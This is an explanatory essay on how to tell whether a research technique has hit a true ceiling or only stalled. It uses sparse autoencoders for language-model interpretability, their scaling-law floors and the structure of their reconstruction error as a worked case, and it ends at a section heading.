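# How a research community can tell whether a technique has reached its ceiling or has only stalled

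## Four reasons progress can stop, and how a sparse autoencoder works

A plateau is a period in which a research technique's measured results stop improving, whatever the cause. A plateau is a ceiling if the technique has reached a limit that no amount of data, computing power or effort can overcome. It is a stall if progress resumes once somebody supplies something missing or corrects a fault. Researchers who have to decide whether to keep working on the technique can spend years on a method that will never do the job if they mistake a ceiling for a stall, or may abandon a method that needed only one more addition if they mistake a stall for a ceiling.

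A ceiling and a stall both look like a plateau, and the flat part of the curve doesn't show whether progress will resume. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how the technique works, how people measure its results, and how many people are still trying to improve it.

A flat progress curve has four common explanations. One is that the technique has reached its own limit. For example, principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises a table of numbers using a few axes that each combine its columns, can return at most as many axes as the table has columns. Extra rows or a faster computer won't help a researcher who needs more axes than that.

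Another reason is that the measure is exhausted or faulty, in which case the technique may still be improving. A test with a maximum score of 100 can barely show improvement among systems that already score 99, and errors in an answer key can leave good systems with lower scores than they deserve.

An input may also be missing, such as a workable training algorithm, enough computing power or data, or an instrument sensitive enough to detect what the method produces. Progress can also stop because most of the people who worked on a technique have left for a newer one. Hardly anyone is then trying to improve it, so the lack of progress is weak evidence about the method itself. These causes can reinforce one another. For example, a faulty test can drive away the people who would have built a missing instrument.

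Even a proven ceiling may apply only to one technique. Principal component analysis cannot extract more directions than a table has columns, but other methods can. Other limits come from the problem itself and apply to every method. For example, no method can predict the part of a measurement that is random noise. Researchers therefore have reason to switch methods when only the technique is limited, but to change the question when the problem is.

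### Neurons, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Sparse autoencoders are a technique for reading the internal workings of language models. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding its working parts. Within about three years they went from early success to disappointing comparisons, and then to a dispute about whether the field had needed them at all.

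A neural network passes its input, as numbers, through a series of layers. In the usage of Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, each output coordinate of a layer's linear map is a neuron, and the value it takes for a given input is its activation. A layer with d neurons therefore yields a list of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A language model produces such a list at each layer for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that it processes. (Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list, and the word has that sense from here on.)

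Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The simplest hope had been that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The researchers also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

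Superposition became the leading explanation. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

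The pentagon works only because the features are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along an absent neighbour's direction gives about 0.31. The network can remove this interference by subtracting a small constant and setting negative values to zero. But if two features are present with an absent one between them, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature and only 0.19 for each of the other two, so any constant large enough to remove the false reading also removes the real ones. Crowding is much less severe in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

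Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of reading such a network by storing red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, has the same position as a salmon made of full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. No method can tell from the point alone which colour was stored, which is a limit of the problem itself. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be present at once. Everything that follows depends on a similar assumption about sparsity.

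Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about their cause, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common inputs, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model must guess among three words three-quarters of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this argument about the training objective, as well as from failed runs, that the approach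 was fundamentally unworkable and had reached its ceiling.

### From dictionary learning to the sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the units worth studying are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, so principal component analysis cannot supply them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how this failure led researchers to sparse dictionary learning, an older family of methods. These methods look for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that adding a few of them together approximates any given data point. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a version that takes little compute. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary.

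Researchers first run the language model over a lot of text and record its activations at one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a model with one layer of 512 neurons. Here, x denotes one such activation.

The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the formula is

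z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The list z is the sparse code, since most of its entries should be zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with a direction that it writes and a set of inputs that activate it. The number of latents, n, is the width of the SAE; Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072. The number active at once, written k or L0, is its sparsity.

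The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the matching number in z sets how much of it to add. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version penalises poor copies. The other term adds up the sizes of the entries in z to penalise codes with a lot of activity, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. This penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strong. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the squared distance.

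Training does not refer to meaning, so researchers look for it afterwards by inspecting the text on which a latent is active. One latent that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. No single neuron in the model did the same. To grade latents by the thousand, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model write a description of each one and then use it to predict the latent's activity on fresh text. Predictions were more accurate for SAE latents than for neurons or principal components, though the advantage had nearly vanished by the model's last layer.

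### Reconstruction error and variance explained

The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. For example, let the activation x be (4, 2, 5) and the average activation be (1, 1, 1). With b set to the average, the encoder subtracts b from x and works on the result, (3, 1, 4). The dictionary holds four latents, one more than the number of entries in the activation, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose the encoder scores each latent by multiplying its direction by (3, 1, 4), entry by entry, and adding the products. The scores are 3, 1, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the latent that scored 5 stays active. The decoder multiplies that latent's direction by 5, which gives (3, 0, 4), and adds the average back to get x̂ = (4, 1, 5). The middle entry is off by 1 and the others match, so the squared error is 1.

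To judge how large that error is, Gao and colleagues divide it by the squared error of always guessing the average. Here that guess is off by (3, 1, 4), for a squared error of 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. The SAE leaves 1/26, or about 3.8 percent, of the variance unexplained and explains the other 96.2 percent. On real data, the two squared errors are totals over many thousands of tokens.

Allowing a second active latent should reduce the error, but with this crude encoder it raises the squared error to 17. The two highest scores are 5 and 4, and the decoder rebuilds the difference as (3, 0, 8). Because the two directions overlap, the code counts the same part of the activation twice. The latent (0.6, 0, 0.8) at strength 5 and the latent (0, 1, 0) at strength 1 would have rebuilt the difference exactly. Training can correct much of this, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders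 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that a single encoder shared by all inputs can still do worse than searching for the best code for each input. Some of an SAE's error may therefore come from a weak encoder even when the dictionary is good.

A low error is also an imperfect goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every possible activation its own latent, which would make the copy perfect but the dictionary useless as an explanation. The choice of metric matters just as much. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on an older metric that treats the damage from setting the activations to zero as the worst case.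 That score makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even poor copies score well by comparison. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory.

### What a disappointing SAE can mean

Suppose researchers want a latent that tracks a model's refusal of harmful requests, and the SAE contains none. Sharkey and colleagues list several possible reasons. The model may not represent refusal as a unit, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the researchers are looking for the wrong thing. The dictionary may be too small, or the training text may be too narrow. There is evidence that narrow training text is the reason in the case of refusal, since SAEs trained on general text mostly lack good latents for it, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them.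 That failure came from missing data, so it is little evidence about the method.

Settings can have effects just as large. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK autoencoder, tested on artificial data built from 128 known directions, recovered 98.4 percent of them with k set to 20 and 23.4 percent with k set to 50. In a language model the true directions are unknown, so a badly chosen k could be mistaken for a failure of the technique.

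Training faults can also look like a ceiling. In wide SAEs, many latents die during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and error rose substantially. Anyone plotting error against width under those conditions could have concluded that wider dictionaries no longer helped. Initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents cut the share to 7 percent in their largest SAE.

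Cunningham and colleagues published the first widely noticed results on language models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October. In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among the most capable models. In 2025, comparisons with simpler classifiers made its advantage look smaller. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had been readable all along. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) disputed this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

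## Estimating a limit from a scaling curve

Researchers who suspect a ceiling can try to measure it by training the same method at several sizes, fitting a formula to the error at each size, and seeing where it levels out. Machine-learning researchers call such formulas scaling laws. For sparse autoencoders, size usually means width, and the error is the share of variance left unexplained.

### Power laws with and without a floor

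Most scaling laws are power laws. The simplest has the form

L(n) = b·n^(−c)

where n is the size, L is the error, and b and c are positive constants. Doubling n multiplies the error by 2^(−c), whatever the starting size. If c is 0.16, each doubling removes about 10.5 percent of the error that remains.

A curve like this never stops falling, but on ordinary axes it appears to level off. Going from 1 million latents to 2 million brings the same proportional gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes a thousand times as many extra latents. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve is a straight line with slope −c, so the apparent plateau disappears.

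A law with a floor has one more constant:

L(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

The constant a is the floor, or irreducible loss, and the other term is the reducible error. On logarithmic axes, the curve slopes down at first and then flattens towards a horizontal line at height a. Subtracting the correct a from every point produces a straight line. Subtracting too little leaves a curve that still flattens, and subtracting too much makes it bend downward. Estimating the floor therefore depends on measuring the curve's bend, which may be very slight over a short range.

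### The scaling law for sparse autoencoders

Gao and colleagues published the best-known law of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4's activations at many widths and sparsities, up to 16 million latents, and found that adding a floor substantially improved their fits. The floor surprised them because an arbitrarily wide autoencoder can copy its input perfectly, so the error should have approached zero. They tentatively suggested that part of each activation has little or no structure for a dictionary to capture.

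Their formula for the error of a fully trained autoencoder of width n and sparsity k is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so it is the floor. For k = 32, ln k is about 3.466. The parts of the first exponent without n add up to 0.401, and exp(0.401) is about 1.49. The parts with n add up to −0.163 times ln n. The floor is exp(−1.615), or about 0.199. This gives

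L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The same steps for k = 128 give a steeper slope, with an exponent of −0.221, and a floor of about 0.177.

| Width | Reducible error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.199 | 0.177 |

At k = 32, the reducible error equals the floor at about 240,000 latents. Beyond that width, most of the error is the floor, which extra latents would not remove. The reducible error still falls, but halving it takes about 71 times more latents, which is why the table jumps from 16.8 million to 1.2 billion. Someone who could only increase the width tenfold from 16.8 million would see the total error fall from 0.30 to about 0.27 and might call that a plateau. The drop would be small because the reducible error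 shrinks slowly and the floor does not shrink.

The floor also depends on k, the number of active latents. With k at 128, the formula gives an error of 0.23 at 16.8 million latents, which is lower than 1.2 billion latents would achieve with k at 32. A floor on the error at one value of k therefore doesn't establish a limit for sparse autoencoders in general. However, with a larger k, descriptions based on token patterns fit the latents less well.

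The formula only works when k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation. At k = 4,096 it still gives a floor of about 0.13, but an autoencoder with as many active latents as the activation has entries could copy the activation exactly. Gao and colleagues saw the trends break down at k = 512 in GPT-2 small, a language model whose activations have 768 entries. The error became much less sensitive to width, and many latents were active on a large share of tokens.

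Even there, the entry for 16.8 million latents is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder that wide but ran out of computing power before it converged, so they left it out of the series. They also describe the individual fits for GPT-4 as noisy, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

### How a short range hides a floor

Suppose the true law has a floor of 0.2 and an equal amount of reducible error at the smallest width tested:

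L(x) = 0.2 + 0.2·x^(−0.25)

where x is the width as a multiple of the smallest one. A researcher who measures the error at x = 1 and x = 4 and assumes that there is no floor will get 0.4·x^(−0.1142).

| Width (x) | Law with a floor | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| 16 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| 65,536 | 0.213 | 0.113 |

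Only one of the two laws approaches a ceiling, but measurements between x = 1 and x = 4 look the same for both. A third measurement at x = 2 would hardly help, because the laws differ there by less than half a percent. They differ by 15 percent at 256 times the smallest width, and by nearly half at 65,536 times.

The published fits without a floor for sparse autoencoders come from a range about this short. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on text embeddings, lists of numbers that each represented the abstract of a scientific paper. They reported that the error followed c·n^(−α), with no floor. The exponent α ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and rose with k, much as the slope does in Gao and colleagues' law. R², the share of the variation in the data that the fit explains, was above 0.93.

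O'Neill and colleagues' result is equally compatible with embeddings having no floor and with their having a floor like the one for GPT-4's activations, because the widths ran only from two to nine times the length of the embedding, or from 3,072 to about 13,800 latents. Over that range, Gao and colleagues' formula for k = 32, which has a large floor, stays within 0.2 percent of a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope of that line is −0.104, so a fit without a floor would also understate how fast the reducible error falls.

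A high R² doesn't show that a fitted curve will extrapolate well, because almost any smooth falling curve has one. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues compare two forms of scaling law for language models. On one full set of training runs, the two forms had R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, but when extrapolated to larger models, the first had about three times the error of the second.

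### How uncertain the fitted constants are

The best-studied floor in machine learning belongs to language models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them and fitted the law

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's loss in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, which exists because even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the group went on to train.

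Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 245 points from a published figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. When they set aside five outliers and refitted the same formula, the estimated floor, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82 (standard error 0.03), a shift of about four standard errors.

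Hoffmann's group confirmed the main cause. They had averaged the misfit over the data points where they should have summed it, and as a result the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. Rounding did further damage. The paper gives β as 0.28, while the comments in its source file give 0.2849, and at 100 billion training tokens that small difference changes the data term by about 13 percent. (Gao and colleagues' constants are safer in this respect: rounding could shift the total error at 16.8 million latents by less than 0.01.)

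The increase in the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82 is large relative to the remaining room for improvement. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.23, and the refitted one gives about 0.16. The corrected fit therefore reduces the estimated improvement still available from scaling by nearly a third.

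The error bars were also wrong. Researchers often estimate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from their own data points, with repeats, refitting the law to each sample and measuring how much the constants vary. Hoffmann's group reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a quantity, calculated from the two exponents, that sets how model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was about fifty times wider. The early stopping had also affected the bootstrap, so the constants barely moved from their starting values.

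A second group recovered 115 points anew from the published graphs and reached almost the same answer. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an interval about 0.045 wide. The narrow interval reappeared when the researchers used a common shortcut, starting each bootstrap fit from the finished one instead of fitting it afresh. Both reanalyses support the Chinchilla work's main practical conclusion, that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

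Most methods for fitting scaling laws still produce a single best curve with no range around it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) offers an alternative. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much uncertainty a single curve can leave out. The standard procedure starts a search from each point in a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. They ran it on four real sets of 81 to 149 training runs, including the Chinchilla data, then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one it returned. At 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, the most extreme of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computing power they predicted a given loss would require.

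Part of that disagreement comes from poor searching. The standard fits had misfits between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible value, and finer grids usually narrowed the range. To find out how much disagreement would remain after a perfect search, Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a method that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest misfit any curve in each box could have. It discards the boxes where even that misfit is too high and splits the others. The remaining boxes contain every good fit, so they give the full range of forecasts. Finding that range took minutes for laws with three constants, but required too much computation for laws with five, such as Chinchilla's.

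### Curves that bend for other reasons

A curve can also flatten because it changes slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one join, or break, it is

L(x) = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Well below x = d, the last factor is close to 1, so the reducible error falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a is the floor, as before. If c₁ is negative but smaller in size than c₀, the curve becomes shallower after the break but keeps falling. If c₁ is negative and larger in size than c₀, the error rises after the break. If c₁ is positive, the curve becomes steeper and an apparent plateau ends.

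Mlodozeniec and Frei show how easily a change of slope can be mistaken for a floor. They generated ten artificial data points, with 2 percent noise, from a curve that has no floor, only a break where the exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33. They then fitted the usual law with a floor to these points. Two of the fits had misfits within 0.12 percent of each other, but when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, they differed by a factor of about 75 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss.

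At that scale, every fit within 1 percent of the best one gave a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. More troubling, the curve that generated the data has a loss of about 0.045 there, far below that range. Branch and bound had found all the good fits of the chosen form, but the form was wrong, and an error bar calculated only from fits of that form does not include the error from choosing it.

Gao and colleagues' floor is open to a similar doubt. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. At that rate, a dictionary 128 times wider removes 18 percent of the error, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 34 million times wider. If GPT-4's activations contain a component like this, its error would be nearly constant over the widths anyone has trained, even though it has no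 floor. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to train a wider dictionary, but it would matter for a claim about what is possible in principle.

Breaks in the other direction are harder to deal with, because a sharp break well beyond the largest run leaves no trace in the earlier points, so no curve fit can anticipate it. Caballero and colleagues trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even with a noiseless simulated curve, they needed data up to the break at 415. A fitted floor therefore holds only if the trend continues, and a stall that is about to end can produce the same fit as a ceiling.

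With enough breaks, a formula can also follow any smooth curve, so a close fit to known points proves little. Caballero and colleagues judged formulas by how well they predicted larger runs left out of the fit. Their formula gave the best forecast on 69 percent of the image-classification tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks in a public benchmark.

The same comparison also gives evidence about whether a floor exists. For the loss of language models at five sizes, adding a floor to a pure power law reduced the forecast error by a factor of about 10 to 22. This strongly supports a floor, which there is also an independent reason to expect in this case. On many of the image tasks, the laws with and without a floor had exactly the same forecast error, as would be expected if the best value for the floor were zero.

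### Training budgets that vary with width

A scaling curve for autoencoders can bend because of how they were trained. Wider dictionaries need more data to converge. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens required grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 128 times wider needs about 23 times as many tokens. If a researcher trains every width on the same number of tokens, the wide dictionaries stop before they converge and their errors come out too high. This raises the right-hand end of the curve and creates an apparent floor that more training would remove. Learning rates can have the same effect, since the highest rate at which training converged fell in proportion to 1/√n.

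O'Neill and colleagues trained every width for about 13,200 steps. Using the same number of steps probably matters little over their narrow range of widths, and any distortion would have flattened the end of the curve, so it is unlikely to have hidden a floor.

One sensible way to set the budget is to train each autoencoder until it converges, as Gao and colleagues did for the law worked out above. The other is to find the lowest error for each amount of computing power, whether or not training has converged. Gao and colleagues needed a floor in both cases, so the floor is less likely to be an artefact of stopping training early. Their rule for the number of tokens must eventually fail, because width grows faster than the data. At a fixed k, a dictionary 128 times wider would give each latent less than a fifth as many tokens on which it is active.

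The result also depends on the autoencoder's design and the model under study. At the same sparsity, error fell faster with width for TopK autoencoders than for the older ReLU design, and larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, concludes that scaling laws do not always carry over between architectures and training strategies. A floor fitted to TopK autoencoders at one layer of GPT-4 applies to that particular setup, and a better encoder could lower it.

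### What a credible floor requires

The range of sizes has to be wide enough that a pure power law fits visibly badly. In the artificial example with a floor of 0.2, a pure power law through the two end points misses the middle of the curve by 0.4 percent over a fourfold range, 1.5 percent over a 16-fold range and 5 percent over a 256-fold range. If repeated runs at the same width differ by 2 percent, a handful of points over a 16-fold range cannot show whether the floor exists. It also helps if the largest runs are big enough that the reducible error has fallen below the supposed floor, because the curve is flatter there.

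The number of points matters because a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit about as well as a lower floor with a gentler one. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 points and good coverage, and their standard error for the floor was still 0.03, almost a fifth of the reducible loss left at Chinchilla's size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so halving this one would take about four times as many runs. Few interpretability groups can train hundreds of autoencoders on a large model, and a floor estimated from ten or so should be reported with a wide interval.

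The strongest test is to fit several formulas to the smaller sizes only, then check which best predicts the result at the largest. A formula that fits better just because it has more constants will tend to lose its advantage in this test. The candidates should include a pure power law, a power law with a floor and a curve that changes slope, since the last two are the easiest to confuse. Caballero and colleagues suggest a similar method for choosing the number of breaks, or changes in slope, which is to set aside the largest of the points meant for fitting.

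Researchers should report error bars for the floor as well as the forecast. To do this, they should refit the curve from scratch on every bootstrap sample and report the full range of floors among fits of nearly equal quality. If that range includes zero, the data are compatible with slow progress and no limit.

By these standards, Gao and colleagues' floor is plausible but unproven. They trained the autoencoders in the series to convergence, and including a floor improved the fit substantially. But they published the constants without standard errors, and the widest autoencoder, which would have made the best held-out test, had not converged. A pure power law drawn through their formula's values at 32,768 and 1.05 million latents predicts an error of 0.283 at 16.8 million latents, while the law with a floor predicts 0.299. Training a few autoencoders of that width to convergence could show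 which law is more accurate, provided that their errors agreed to within a percent or two.

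## What the remaining reconstruction error consists of

A fitted floor estimates how much error would remain in a very wide dictionary, but it doesn't show what that error consists of. Suppose two SAEs each leave 20 percent of the variance unexplained. In one, the missing part consists of thousands of rare concepts, each of which would get its own latent in a wider dictionary. In the other, it consists of structure that no sum of a few fixed directions can reproduce. Adding latents will reduce the first SAE's error, but reducing the second's requires a different design, or at least different settings.

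Researchers can look for the difference directly, because they have the full reconstruction error for every token.

### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) analyzed these errors. They studied SAEs for three open language models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1. The SAEs came from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The researchers ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct those more easily, which left about 247,000 activations.

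They then fitted a linear regression to predict the error e = x − x̂ from the activation x. The regression finds the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e. The predicted part, Bx, is the linear error, and the rest, e − Bx, is the nonlinear error. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and scored it on the other 97,000, so memorising the first set could not improve the score.

When a dictionary is missing a direction, the resulting error is a linear function of the input. In the worked example given earlier, the SAE rebuilt (3, 1, 4) as (3, 0, 4), for an error of (0, 1, 0). If a dictionary has no latent for the middle entry and rebuilds the other two perfectly, the error is always the middle entry by itself, so a matrix that keeps that entry and deletes the others predicts the error exactly. Mistakes in choosing latents cause errors that no single matrix can predict, because they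 depend on which latents are active. When a second latent became active in the example, the error jumped to (0, 1, −4).

The regression predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider dictionaries, which fits the idea that part of the linear error consists of concepts that wider dictionaries learn. By contrast, at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, with sparsity held fixed, the nonlinear error took up about the same share of the activation's variance at every width up to about 1 million latents. At four other layers it fell somewhat as width increased, but the trend is uncertain because Gemma Scope has few SAEs there.

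The regression appears to do more than correct for shrinkage in Gemma Scope's rebuilt activations, which are about 10 percent too short. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. If the regression only corrected for shrinkage, the two would point in the same direction and the similarity would be near 1.

When they extended the trends to larger widths, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain however wide the dictionary became, so a linear error is not always one that width can remove. To account for this, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three components:

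error = missing concepts + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is anything in the activation that involves too many directions at once for a sparse code, such as noise. The introduced error arises when the SAE inaccurately rebuilds concepts it has learned. Widening the SAE reduces only the number of missing concepts. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear error is mostly missing concepts and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. If so, the SAE creates much of the error that stays constant in the middle layers, and that error does not come from undiscovered structure in the language model.

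Engels and colleagues checked this interpretation on data where they knew the answer. They took an SAE's outputs, which are sparse sums of known directions, and passed them through the same SAE again with some of its latents masked. They added noise to the inputs to stand in for the dense part, and noise to the outputs to stand in for the introduced error. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, where it gave a curved line instead of a flat one even without noise. They think random directions may lack some structure that real ones have. The interpretation therefore depends on real activations resembling SAE outputs, which is one of the things in doubt.

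### Whether the two parts differ

If the linear error contains more unlearned concepts than the nonlinear error, the two should differ in other tests, such as how well a linear probe can predict the error's length. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular features, one with strength 2 when present and the other with strength 3. Its squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. A linear probe can produce exactly these numbers by multiplying the first feature's strength by 2 and the second's by 3, then adding the results. The squared length of a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore be easy to predict linearly. Across 329 SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that the length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict than that of the linear error.

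They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from an SAE with 16,000 latents, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left about 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both gaps are in the predicted direction, but they are small, and they should have been much larger if one part were clean concepts and the other structureless noise.

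The nonlinear error also worsens the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the rebuilt activation and ran the rest of the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A weak encoder could be causing the floor, since it computes each code in one step. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the layer 20 SAEs and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good code for each activation using the same number of latents. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best code, but the result makes it unlikely that the encoder alone causes the floor.

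The nonlinear error stayed nearly constant while sparsity was fixed, but it fell when more latents were active. The limit may therefore come from using so few directions at a time.

### Why a few flat directions miss a curve

The curve y = x²/2 is a shallow bowl that touches the horizontal axis at zero. A code with one active latent, pointing along the axis, can represent every point on the axis and no others. At x = 0.2 the curve is 0.02 above the axis, and at x = 0.4 it is 0.08 above. Doubling the distance from the point of contact quadruples the gap, which is why mathematicians call it a second-order error. A more sharply curved bowl has a larger gap at every distance.

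An SAE can close the gap in two ways. It can add a latent that points straight up and use both at once, since their sum reaches every point on the paper, including those on the curve. Or it can keep one latent active at a time and use many of them, each covering a short stretch, as short straight strokes can imitate a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as capturing a manifold globally and the second, also known as tiling, as capturing it locally. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.

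Both solutions can require many more latents as the number of dimensions grows. A surface with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so the global solution can require d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. That is 27 for a surface with 6 dimensions and 230 for one with 20, while the SAEs in these studies typically have 50 or 60 active latents. The number of patches needed for tiling grows even faster. Halving the length of the strokes along a curve takes twice as many strokes, but halving the width of the patches on a 20-dimensional surface takes about a million times as many patches. Tiling may need fewer latents than patches, because patches can share latents, but this growth is still a reason that a wider dictionary might barely reduce this kind of error.

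Curvature can also produce either the linear or the nonlinear error in Engels and colleagues' split. With a single flat direction under the bowl, the missing height is one coordinate of the activation, so a matrix can compute it and the error is linear. With many patches, the missing part depends on which patch is in use, so the error is nonlinear. A large linear error therefore doesn't prove that concepts are missing.

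### Curvature across 68 layers

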